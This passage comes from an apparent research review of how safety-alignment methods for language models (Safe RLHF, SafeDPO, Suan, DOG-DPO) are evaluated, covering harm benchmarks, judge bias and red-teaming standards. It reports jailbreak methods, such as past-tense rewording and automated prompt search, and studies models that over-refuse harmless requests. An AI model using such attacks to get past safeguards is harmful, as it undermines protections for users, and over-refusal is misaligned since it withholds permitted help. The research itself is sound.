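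People and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses in pairs, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Dai and colleagues converted the results to Elo scores. On harmlessness, Beaver-v3 scored 238 points higher than Alpaca-7B with human judges, which corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons, and 268 points higher with GPT-4. On helpfulness, it scored 364 points higher with human judges and 245 points higher with GPT-4.

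GPT-4 scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately, but part of the harmlessness score may measure helpfulness. The harmlessness prompt instructed GPT-4 to favor the response that "follows the user's instructions and provides harmless information", and to look for more helpful information once a response was safe.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the separate labels mattered. They collected a single overall preference for each pair of first-round responses and ran ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

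### SafeDPO

Safe RLHF takes a lot of compute because it needs two extra models and reinforcement learning. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a small change to the data that would let DPO get a similar result. The final version (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

They return to the strict constraint, under which every unsafe response is forbidden. Suppose an unsafe response has a reward of minus infinity. The factor e^(r/β) in DPO's exact solution is then zero, so the best model never produces that response. In any comparison between a safe and an unsafe response, the safe one must win. Kim and colleagues show that it is enough to edit the helpfulness pairs in advance:

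- If the more helpful response is safe, keep the pair.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

Ordinary DPO on the edited pairs then has the same solution as the strict problem, provided the starting model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability for every prompt. Kim and colleagues also subtract a margin Δ inside σ when one response is safe and the other isn't, much as Amini and colleagues did with their offset. They prove that the margin leaves the best solution unchanged. *BSO* (2026), a rival method, describes the margin as a heuristic because nothing in the original objective calls for it. The margin matters little in practice, since the share of harmless responses was already high with Δ = 0, though setting Δ to 50 made the model less helpful.

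The training data came from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public dataset from the Peking University project with about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. Each entry has a prompt, two responses, a helpfulness preference, a safety preference and two safe/unsafe labels. SafeDPO's responses to the test prompts were about 97% harmless according to a cost model from the Safe RLHF project, and 100% harmless according to GPT-4. The theorem guarantees no unsafe responses for a perfect solution, but training on 27,000 pairs only approximates that solution, as the cost model's figure shows.

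The best evidence for separate safety labels comes from a test by Kim and colleagues, who trained several versions of the same model and ran them on the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, a public test set, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. DPO on helpfulness preferences produced harmless responses to 14.5% of the prompts. Removing every training pair in which the preferred response was unsafe raised this only to 26.5%. DPO on harmlessness preferences reached 81.5%, Safe RLHF 84.5% and SafeDPO 100%, although SafeDPO also refused more harmless requests than the others. The three DPO models used the same algorithm, so the large differences between them come from the labels.

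### ShaPO, DOG-DPO and Suan

Three papers from 2026 continue this line of work, and each takes on a different problem.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) worry in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* that small changes to a model's parameters can undo its safety training. They found that changes to fewer than 0.5% of neurons, chosen for their link to safety, accounted for over 80% of the worst-case increase in the training loss. Their method, ShaPO, repeatedly looks for the small change to such neurons that would do the most damage, and trains the model to keep its preferences even under that change. They trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and tested on five sets of safety prompts, four of them from other sources. They also deliberately flipped some training labels. ShaPO consistently did better than popular preference methods in these tests. They use "robustness"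 to mean safety on new kinds of prompts and after training on noisy labels, rather than safety against an attacker.

In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) leave the loss unchanged and choose which pairs of responses to train on. They represent each pair by the difference between the model's internal representations of the two responses, and select pairs whose differences point in varied directions. Training on 30,000 of the 259,000 available pairs produced most of the safety gains of training on all of them. Their safety tests use real attacks, including AutoDAN-HGA, which automatically searches for wordings that get past a model's training.

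They then partly undo the separation when they combine their results. One score averages the four attack tests, and another, called "utility", averages tests of truthfulness and toxicity. An overall score averages those two, so a gain in utility can offset a loss of resistance to attacks.

*Suan* tries to fix the side effect of DPO described earlier, in which the preferred response becomes less likely during training. It adds a term to the loss that pulls the probabilities of both responses back toward those of the reference model. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained eight open models on PKU-SafeRLHF and sent each of them 1,590 harmful requests from four public sets. They call the results attack success rates, but the figures measure harm on a test set, because the requests were not altered to get past safety training. The paper leaves jailbreaks (prompts designed to do that) to future work.

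The abstract says that Suan achieves "superior safety alignment". Suan greatly reduced harm. On HarmBench, one of the four sets, the rate for Llama 3.1 fell from 39.1% before preference training to 8.2%. But SafeDPO reached 4.3% and ordinary DPO 3.2%. Across all eight models and four sets, SafeDPO had a lower rate than Suan in all 32 comparisons, and DPO did in 31. Cherednichenko and Klypa answer that some of these low rates are meaningless because the model's output quality had collapsed, and that DPO and SafeDPO refuse many more harmless requests. They define the goal as a model that is harmless, helpful and compliant, and on that definition Suan may well be the best of the three. But a reader who takes "safety" to mean "less harm" would still be misled by the abstract.

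| Algorithm | Training data | Safety test | Main safety result | Kind of claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (2023) | Its own labelled pairs, from three rounds | Its own prompt set, size not stated; crowdworkers, GPT-4 and a cost model as judges | Harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, judged by crowdworkers | Test-set harm and preference fit |
| SafeDPO (2025) | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, about 27,000 entries | About 3,000 prompts from the same dataset, judged by a cost model and GPT-4; 100 of them also judged by people; 200 XSTest prompts judged by GPT-5.1 | About 97% harmless (cost model), 100% (GPT-4), 94.3% (people) | Test-set harm |
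| ShaPO (2026) | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, in some runs with flipped labels | Five sets of safety prompts, one from the training dataset | Safer than popular preference methods | Test-set harm |
| DOG-DPO (2026) | 30,000 of 259,000 pairs from five datasets | Attack success rate on AutoDAN-HGA (520 prompts), WildJailbreak (200), JailbreakBench (100) and HarmBench (200, with keyword matching and a GPT judge) | Most of the safety gain from using all the pairs | Attack resistance |
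| Suan (2026) | PKU-SafeRLHF, about 27,000 entries | 1,590 unaltered harmful requests from four sets; judge not named | Less harm than before preference training, more than with SafeDPO | Test-set harm |

All five papers test for harm directly, which is a clear improvement over the win rates in method papers such as SimPER. None of them tests an ordinary-use or disposition claim, and only DOG-DPO uses attack resistance as its main safety measure.

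### Scoring a model with a related cost model

Like a reward model, a cost model has flaws that training can exploit. If the same cost model then grades the result, it will again miss the harmful responses it missed during training, and the harm will look like an improvement. This objection applies to *BeaverTails*, which presents lower scores from a fixed cost model as evidence that Safe RLHF made Alpaca-7B more harmless.

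To avoid this problem, Dai and colleagues trained a new "unified" cost model for their quick evaluations, using labels from all three rounds. They point out that they never used it to train a Beaver model. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) scores its models with the cost model from the first round of Safe RLHF. It also notes that this cost model played no part in training, and it adds GPT-4o as a second judge.

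This answer deals with the most direct form of the problem, but two models that learned from the same labels can fail on the same cases. The unified model is also only moderately accurate. On held-out data, it classified responses as safe or unsafe with 85.8% accuracy and picked the more harmful response of a pair 70.4% of the time.

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) offers a different defence. It used the published Beaver reward and cost models to relabel 10,000 training entries, trained on the new labels, and scored the results with the same two models. The paper argues that this is fair because the scorer is, by construction, the source of the true preferences. That is correct, and the film-review experiment in the DPO paper was fair for the same reason. The setup is a good test of how well an algorithm fits given preferences, but it would be circular as a test of harm.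 The paper's experiments with human labels used a GPT judge instead.

SafeDPO trains on human labels without a cost model, but the unified cost model that scored it comes from the same project as its training data. Kim and colleagues also had five people judge two responses from each model to 100 of the test questions, which allows a rough check on how much the circularity matters. The scores run from 0 to 1.

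| | Safety, human judges | Helpfulness, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.43 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

The related cost model measured safety quite well. Its figure of 97% for SafeDPO is within the margin of error of the human figure, and that margin is about three points for 200 responses. GPT-4's figure of 100% was too high. Human raters also confirmed the big improvement in safety over the starting model. Their ratings don't show whether SafeDPO or Safe RLHF is safer, because the gap between them is only about two responses in 200.

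The automatic helpfulness scores were badly wrong. The Beaver reward model scored SafeDPO well above the starting model, and GPT-4 rated it the most helpful of all the methods, but the human judges found the starting model far more helpful. Kim and colleagues explain that the dataset's annotators used a different idea of helpfulness from these judges, and that GPT-4 may favor safer responses even when asked only about helpfulness. If GPT-4 does favor safer responses, asking a judge about harm and helpfulness separately doesn't guarantee that the two scores measure different things. The case for separate scores then depends on checking the helpfulness judge as carefully as the harm judge.

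### Testing on prompts from the training distribution

SafeDPO's main test is also weak because its 3,000 test prompts come from the same dataset as its training prompts. A model can learn to recognize the topics and phrasing of one dataset and refuse whatever resembles them, without becoming safer on requests that look different. Zhao and colleagues write that safety training "still suffers from severe overfitting", and Yang and colleagues cite evidence that models with good scores on curated safety tests can still respond harmfully to unfamiliar prompts.

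Dai and colleagues explain that they built their own test because no existing one covered both helpfulness and safety. They kept its public prompts out of training and added prompts from their attacks, which made it harder. But these attack prompts came from the same rounds of attacks as those in the training set, so Beaver-v3 had trained on very similar prompts. Kim and colleagues list their reliance on PKU-SafeRLHF as a limitation, which the XSTest experiment partly addresses.

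*Suan* provides the most useful evidence because it tested SafeDPO independently. All four of its sets of harmful requests came from outside the training data. Across all models and sets, the attack success rate was between 0.6% and 8.0% with SafeDPO, compared with between 18.7% and 53.9% for the same models before preference training. The effect of training on one dataset therefore carried over to direct harmful requests from other sources.

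Some of these low rates came with a large loss of helpfulness. For Gemma-2, SafeDPO cut the rate on AdvBench, another of the four sets, from 46.4% to 1.4%, but the model's helpfulness score on AlpacaEval fell from 4.37 to 2.13 out of 5. Suan ran SafeDPO with its published default settings but chose the settings for its own method partly by that method's scores on three of the tests it reports, so better tuning might have preserved more of SafeDPO's helpfulness. The Gemma-2 result could mean that the model had learned to avoid harm, or that it had become worse at answering anything.

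## The case for attack tests, defined harms and independent checks

The papers on Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and their successors measure harm directly, but mostly by sending a model harmful requests written in advance. A method's inventors usually run its tests themselves. Outside this line of work, some researchers who study attacks on machine learning want safety claims to rest on tests in which someone tries hard to make the model fail, and some who study measurement want harm defined before anyone counts it. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the evidence for a safety claim should get stronger as the possible damage gets worse, and that outsiders should check the most serious claims.

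### A decade of broken defences

In 2014, researchers showed that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Others spent the next decade proposing defences. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that later evaluations bypassed more than 50 defences published at top machine learning conferences, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out.

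Many of these defences failed because they made the classifier's weak points harder to find without removing them. An attacker with full access to a classifier usually looks for a damaging change by calculating the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel affects the classifier's error. Some defences added randomness, or a processing step with no usable gradient, so the standard attack failed and the defence looked sound. But an attacker could average the gradient over the randomness, or replace the processing step with a smooth approximation, and a few techniques like these broke most defences.

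Schwinn and colleagues define what a robustness test is trying to measure:

δ*(x) = the maximum of d( f(x), f(x̃) ) over all x̃ in C(x)

Here f is the model, x is the original input, and C(x) is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use. The function d measures how far the output moves, so δ* is the largest change an attacker can cause. Nobody can compute δ* exactly for most practical networks. A successful attack shows that δ* is at least as large as the change it caused. A mathematical proof can show that δ* is below some limit, but such proofs are very hard to get for models as large as a chatbot. A failed attack provides no such limit, because a better attack might succeed.

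For this reason, robustness researchers put little trust in fixed tests, which use prompts written in advance and not tailored to the model or defence being tested. They prefer adaptive tests, in which someone who knows how the defence works designs an attack against it.

This history is a strong warning about claims of attack resistance, but a weaker one about other safety claims. The broken image defences were supposed to stop attackers, whereas SafeDPO's main result is that a model gave few harmful responses to about 3,000 prompts, which stays true even if an attacker can get harmful responses from it. The figure of 50 also has no denominator, so it doesn't give the chance that a new defence will fail. The warning applies most clearly when a paper calls its model "robust", or calls it "safe" without saying whether anyone attacked it.

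### Why language models are harder to attack-test

Schwinn and colleagues worry that research on language models will repeat this pattern and be slower to correct it. People disagree about which responses are harmful, so it is harder to judge whether an attack on a language model succeeded than to check whether an attack changed an image classifier's label.

Automated attacks also work less well on text than on images. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but words have no equivalent small change, so the attacker has to search through possible prompts, whose number grows exponentially with length. In early 2025, people who wrote jailbreaks by hand still did better than automated attacks, which often failed even against undefended models. Schwinn and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion combined hand-designed prompts with automated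 search and succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models that would have looked much safer under weaker attacks.

Image researchers could also catch a bad test by letting the attacker change an image without limit. The attacker can then replace it with a different picture, so the attack should always succeed, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the test. This check doesn't work for language models, because an automated attack can fail even when it is allowed to use any prompt.

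Schwinn and colleagues also doubt that outsiders will break published defences for language models as often as they did for image classifiers. Attacks on large models take a lot of computing power and human effort, and few researchers have the resources or a reason to attack someone else's method. A defence could then keep its reputation only because nobody has attacked it properly.

They propose tests that are simpler, more reproducible and easier to measure. Researchers could test whether an attack gets a model to use slurs, which a program can detect without an LLM judge. They could also train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a hidden phrase, so they know in advance that a successful attack exists. Using open models would make the results repeatable, since companies can change their commercial models at any time.

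Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simple tests can miss real dangers. For example, researchers found that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past most leading models. Automated attacks had missed this weakness, and a test about slurs probably would have too. Testing whether a model uses slurs under attack gives a clear result but covers only one small part of safety, so Schwinn and colleagues' proposal is better suited to comparing attack algorithms than to supporting a broad safety claim.

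### Defining harm before counting it

Measurement researchers start earlier, with the choice of what to count. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) explain a scheme that Wallach and colleagues adapted from social science. It begins with a background concept, a loose idea that different people understand differently. Researchers turn this into a systematised concept, one explicit definition for a stated purpose. They then build an instrument and use it to produce measurements.

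In the QuietPO example, the background concept is harm, and the systematised concept is practical help with a crime. The 500 requests and the judge are the instrument, and the harm rates of 8% and 12% are the measurements. A written definition lets a reader check whether the requests and the judge fit it, which the reader couldn't do if the team went straight from "harm" to the 500 requests.

According to Branford and Kraft, the review of 445 language model benchmarks mentioned earlier found that more than half used a contested definition of what they measured, or none. Slightly under half gave no argument or evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. The review covered benchmarks of all kinds, while *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, looked at 210 safety benchmarks.

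| Feature of the benchmark | Number out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges some uncertainty | 198 | 94% |
| Uses fixed data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only predefined risks | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on a pass/fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges rather than conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Grounds its definitions or measures in an outside framework | 79 | 38% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
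| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

A benchmark tests only predefined risks if its designers chose both the risk and the prompts that might trigger it, as with a fixed list of jailbreaks. So a benchmark can contain attacks and still be among the 81% that test only predefined risks. Another 33 benchmarks look for new ways to trigger a known risk, such as by rewriting prompts automatically. Only seven go further, and two of those look for risks that nobody had anticipated.

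A pass/fail rate counts all failures equally, although some do much more damage than others. HarmBench, from which both *Suan* and *DOG-DPO* took test prompts, reports a single attack success rate across very different kinds of harm. Schwinn and colleagues point out that these harms include copyright violations. Some developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing existing text, so those models may do it without any attack, and the benchmark then counts a design choice as a lack of robustness. Of the 36 safety benchmarks that do distinguish levels of severity, only 14 give a principled reason for the levels.

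Yu and colleagues want an outside framework, such as a regulation or a clinical standard, because a score otherwise has no known relation to real-world harm. Halving a toxicity score, for example, doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users.

Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative rather than precise. The counts also give every benchmark equal weight, however many researchers use it. If most method papers use the same few benchmarks, the quality of those few matters much more than the average across all 210. Some features in the table also have advantages. Fixed prompts, for instance, make it easy to compare two algorithms.

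A paper can run attack tests without defining harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the model that judged the responses, and 23 gave none (some papers combined approaches). Reusing a definition is often sensible because it lets researchers compare results. Giving no definition is a bigger problem. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a model responds to a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that it is false. The attack succeeded if success means that the model didn't refuse, but it probably failed if the response has to be one that could plausibly hurt someone.

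Researchers can be asked to define harm in advance and still be criticized for testing only predefined risks, because they can define the harm and leave the search for triggers open. A team could define harm as a dangerous error about a drug dose, then let people or programs look for any conversation that produces one. The 33 benchmarks that search for new triggers work roughly like this. This approach doesn't help with harms that nobody has thought of, and Yu and colleagues want more open-ended exploration for those.

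A more serious difficulty is that experts may not agree on a definition. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks. One, who works on mental health, said even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. He held training sessions and several rounds of labelling to get acceptable agreement. Another thought a benchmark should record such disagreement because, for example, stereotypes differ between parts of the world. A paper can still define harm, name the people whose judgment it used and report how often they disagreed.

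### Evidence in proportion to the stakes

Navaie argues that safety research has to show that a system will not do something, even when users push it to. Examples of good behaviour are much weaker evidence for this than successful examples are for the usual claim in AI research, that a system can do something. Navaie also argues that safety research should put a limit on the worst outcome, whereas most AI research reports average performance.

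A paper can meet one of these standards but not the other. *DOG-DPO*, for example, looks for harmful behaviour under attack but averages the results of four attack tests. If three attacks almost never work and the fourth usually does, the average looks fairly good, but a real attacker would use the fourth.

Navaie compares AI safety with aviation, where designers aim for a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. Navaie uses the comparison to support a general principle that a claim needs stronger evidence when a mistake would be more severe or harder to reverse. Navaie doesn't propose the same number for AI, which has no comparable accident statistics and no settled list of the ways it can fail.

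The demand to show an absence of harm cannot be met literally, because people can send a chatbot an unlimited variety of prompts. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can guarantee safety and asks instead for research records that outsiders can inspect and challenge. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, is more optimistic about common harms, arguing that a clean result on an ordinary benchmark can be good evidence for them being absent.

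The principle of proportion is more useful for judging method papers, and it doesn't always raise the standard. A research model with 2.8 billion parameters that nobody will deploy can do little damage, so a modest harm test may be enough for a modest claim about it. Navaie likewise expects much less of exploratory work than of work that claims to reduce catastrophic or deceptive failures. But when an abstract presents a method as ready to deploy, as *DNAlign*'s does, the standard should depend on the damage the deployed product could do.

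### How often papers run attack tests

To see how far current research meets these standards, Navaie preregistered a study of at least 30 alignment papers, each to be coded by two people. So far, Navaie has published a pilot on ten papers, which Navaie coded alone.

| Practice | Papers out of 10 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses limitations or remaining risk | 9 | 59.6–98.2% |
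| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Cites independent verification of its main claim | 0 | 0–27.8% |

This pilot is too small to show much. With an interval of 17% to 69%, adversarial testing could be quite rare or the norm. The pilot also had only one coder, so we can't tell whether someone else would have coded the papers the same way.

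The 40% figure depends heavily on which papers Navaie included. The four papers with adversarial results were the three on red-teaming or safety evaluation and the one on robustness, topics that center on attacks. None of the four RLHF papers or the two on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) reported any. If the sample had been eight RLHF papers and two on red-teaming, the same pattern would have given 20%. The RLHF papers are the closest to method papers. For their result of zero out of four, the same statistical formula gives an interval from 0% to 49%.

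Navaie argues that the last row is enough to show that independent verification can't be common. That is probably right, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. Even if one paper in five cited such verification, there would be about an 11% chance that a random sample of ten included no such paper. The measure is also hard for a new paper to meet, because other teams usually replicate a result after it is published. But authors could arrange an outside audit or red-team test before publishing, and none of the ten papers cited one.

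Navaie also scored eight hand-picked, influential papers from 0 to 2 on a longer list of practices. The four on RLHF all scored zero for structured red-teaming, while the two on red-teaming and safety evaluation averaged 1.5. This fits the pilot, although a second person scored only three of the eight papers. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every area, but its average in the table is 0.75 for RLHF and 1 for both interpretability and robustness. Those are middling scores, so the audit supports the claim less well than Navaie suggests.

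Nobody appears to have published a larger count of how often method papers run attack tests, but two surveys cover related questions. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the original study behind the HH data. Fewer than half were about safety, and most used the data as an optimization benchmark or cited the study as background. This suggests that many researchers who use HH data aren't trying to study safety, but the survey didn't record attack tests. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) looked at 40 papers on the safety evaluation of language models and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse their attack success rates in more depth. It gives no estimate of how many method papers include attack tests.

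Some method papers include attack tests. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports results for 20 jailbreak techniques across 44 categories of harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench. *EASE* (2025), which proposes a safety method for small models, tests it on several public sets, including 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online and 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. The method also draws on 10,000 prompts from WildJailbreak's training set, so the WildJailbreak test may be easier than it looks.

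These sets are fixed, so they test only whether a model withstands attacks that people already know about. This is still better evidence than a test with only direct requests. Image defences also withstood known attacks, at least when their inventors tested them, but began to fail when somebody designed an attack for the particular defence.

### Who does the checking

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) reports more thorough safety testing than most method papers. Besides running standard benchmarks, the researchers had their security team expand 808 starting prompts into about 15,000 attacks. In the most advanced attacks, another language model held a conversation of up to 20 turns with the target and chose each message based on the earlier ones. This is much closer to how a real attacker behaves. But the security team belongs to the same organization as the method's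 inventors, so its tests aren't an independent check.

Rival researchers sometimes provide an independent check, as *Suan* did for SafeDPO. They have reason to make an older method look bad, so their results are most convincing when they favour that method, as *Suan*'s results on harm did.

Companies that deploy models have the strongest practical reason to find out whether a method works, and the interviews by Li and colleagues suggest that they don't rely on public benchmarks to do so. Participants who worked in industry had developed some published benchmarks themselves, but they described using internal evaluations instead. They base these evaluations on red-teaming, user logs and feedback, and change them constantly.

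The developers also knew little about what happened to their benchmarks after publication. One had posted his online and presented it at a conference, but told the interviewers, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used". Without feedback, he had little reason to improve it. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that AI companies would soon train on any prompt he published, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset. He also thought that companies sometimes use safety benchmarks for public relations. Another participant worried that benchmarks could give developers "a false sense" of safety.

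The five interviewees were recruited mainly through the interviewers' own contacts and social media, so they can't represent the whole field. If their experience is typical, it weakens the argument that method papers can leave safety testing to deployers. Deployers may well do the testing, and do it better than a public benchmark could, but they rarely share these internal evaluations. Readers who are told that a new algorithm makes models safer can then judge the claim only by the paper's own tests.

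## Does winning comparisons mean causing less harm?

In many method papers, the main evidence for a new algorithm is a win rate. A win rate can rank a more harmful method above a safer one, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose a test compares each of two methods with a baseline on 730 benign prompts and 270 prompts that ask for something harmful. For each prompt, a judge picks the more helpful response, as in the DPO paper. Both methods win 60% of the comparisons on benign prompts. On the harmful prompts, one method complies and wins 55%, while the other refuses and wins 20%.

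| | Wins on 730 benign prompts | Wins on 270 harmful prompts | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method that complies | 438 | 148.5 | 58.7% |
| Method that refuses | 438 | 54 | 49.2% |

The refusing method never assists with a harmful request and is as helpful as its rival with benign ones, but it looks worse than the rival in comparisons, and slightly worse than the baseline. To catch up with the rival, it would have to win 73% of the comparisons on benign prompts.

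The gap between the two methods is the share of harmful prompts multiplied by the difference in win rates on them, or 27% × 35 points. If the test had no harmful prompts, the two methods would tie. A judge that scores only helpfulness therefore either penalizes the safer method or can't distinguish it from the other.

These figures are invented, but real experiments can show the same pattern. For example, the model that Huang and colleagues trained on helpfulness preferences won most of its comparisons with the starting model but gave more harmful responses.

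### How people vote when a chatbot refuses

The calculation depends on how often refusals win. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured this using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see responses from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. Pasch trained a classifier to recognize refusals and ran it on nearly 50,000 single-exchange comparisons. The classifier separated ethical refusals, where the model declines because a request seems harmful or inappropriate, from technical ones, where the stated reason is a lack of information or ability.

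| Response | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Ethical refusal, prompt flagged by a moderation filter | 11% | 43% | 45% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of comparisons with ordinary answers. Some of these losses were deserved, since OpenAI's moderation filter flagged only 30% of the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds, and the rest included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. But even on flagged prompts, refusals lost about four times as often as they won.

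If a tie counts as half a win, refusals of flagged prompts score about 34%, so the example's 20% is somewhat low. At 34%, the refusing method's overall win rate would be about 53%, still well below 58.7%.

LLM judges tend to rate ethical refusals more favorably than people do. GPT-4, for example, preferred the DPO model's refusal to give out a home address. If a judge strongly favors caution, refusals could win most comparisons on harmful prompts, which would give the safer method the higher win rate. The overall win rate alone doesn't show whether the judge favored or penalized refusals.

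A safer method also doesn't have to refuse flatly. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Responses that gave general information without actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Pasch found that longer ethical refusals won more often. A higher win rate on harmful prompts could therefore come from more harmful answers or from better-written refusals.

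### What LLM judges rewarded in 2024

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked whether LLM judges' preferences match progress on more concrete measures, including safety. They had noticed that abstracts were claiming less harm and better reasoning based on judge scores. Eight of the 19 published methods and datasets they list relied only on LLM judges in the main text.

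Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 prompts. The judge, a version of GPT-4, writes its own answer to each prompt, then compares a model's response with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale from much better to much worse. It judges every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate. The judge's instructions mention mistakes, helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity and missing information, but not safety.

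Feuer and colleagues rewrote these instructions so that the judge had to compare the responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. The new instructions defined safety as responding only to the safe parts of a prompt if a full answer would break the law or could hurt someone, and told the judge not to favor longer responses. Feuer and colleagues then calculated how closely a model's score on each criterion correlated with its overall score. The models were mostly versions of Llama-3-8B with different post-training. The table gives the average correlation for four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

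| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The near-perfect correlation for style doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, because a judge's general impression of a response could raise or lower all its ratings at once. In Feuer and colleagues' own analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments, the ratings for style, completeness and correctness largely rose and fell together, which fits this explanation.

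The result for safety is even harder to interpret. Most models had nearly identical safety scores, and three underlying factors explained 64% of the variation in all five ratings but only 4% of the variation in safety. Arena-Hard's prompts are mostly about programming, data and other technical or business subjects, so the responses probably differed little in safety. The correlation can't show how the same judges would weigh safety on dangerous requests.

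### The deliberate-flaw experiment

Feuer and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing cause and effect. They added one type of flaw to all of their top-scoring model's responses and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to the responses | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Rewritten with as few different words as possible | 8% |
| One important fact changed to make it wrong | 13% |
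| Made as short as possible | 63% |
| Rewritten in a rude, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalized sarcasm far more than factual errors, although most people would rather have a rude answer than a wrong one on anything important. But the changes were not equally large. In the published example, the user asks for help building a chatbot that answers questions from data files, and the original response is a plan about a page long. The wrong version changes one line, which now advises against putting the data into a consistent format, while the sarcastic version has jeering remarks throughout. A judge could therefore miss the error much more easily than the tone.

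The abstract says that judges put style ahead of "factuality and safety", but the experiment supports only the claim about factuality, because none of the four changes was meant to make a response dangerous. The finding still matters indirectly for harm, since a judge that gives little weight to factual errors could also give little weight to a wrong drug dose.

### Win rates compared with measured safety

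Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench to measure progress without relying on an overall judgment of which response is better. It combines 19 existing benchmarks with known correct answers, for a total of about 152,000 test items. It gives separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety, as rough measures of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. The safety score draws on 12 benchmarks covering jailbreaks, toxic text, social bias and other topics.

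They started with three versions of Llama-3-8B, each trained to imitate a different set of example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then trained each version further with DPO on UltraFeedback's general preference data.

| Data for supervised fine-tuning | Arena-Hard, before and after DPO | Safety, before and after DPO | World knowledge, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 25.5 → 24.5 |
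| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 23.2 → 21.4 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 23.6 → 21.8 |

After DPO, the Arena-Hard win rate rose by at least half for all three models. Safety rose by 5 points for the Magpie model and by less than 1 point for the other two, while world knowledge fell for all three. Before DPO, the models' ranking by win rate was the reverse of their ranking by safety, but with only three models this could easily be chance.

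The appendix compares five preference algorithms applied to the UltraChat model. All five raised its win rate, but four lowered its safety score, which started at 47.9. ORPO lowered it the most, to 43.1. IPO produced the highest win rate and the highest safety score, 48.5. The safety score after DPO is 46.8 in the appendix but 48.5 in the main results, so DPO may have made this model slightly less safe. The starting win rate also differs between the two sets of results, but all five final win rates are higher than either starting figure.

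These experiments address harm more directly than the ones on style. They show that a method that wins more comparisons sometimes makes a model safer and sometimes doesn't. Feuer and colleagues go further in their abstract, writing that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, which is a strong conclusion to draw from so few models.

A defender of win rates could reasonably reply that general preference data shouldn't be expected to make a model safer. The same objection applies to method papers that train on UltraFeedback and then claim a gain in safety.

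The safety score also combines benchmarks for different problems, and Feuer and colleagues appear to weight each benchmark by its size. If so, BBQ, a large set of questions about social bias, makes up about 45% of the score, and a model could raise its score a lot without refusing any more dangerous requests.

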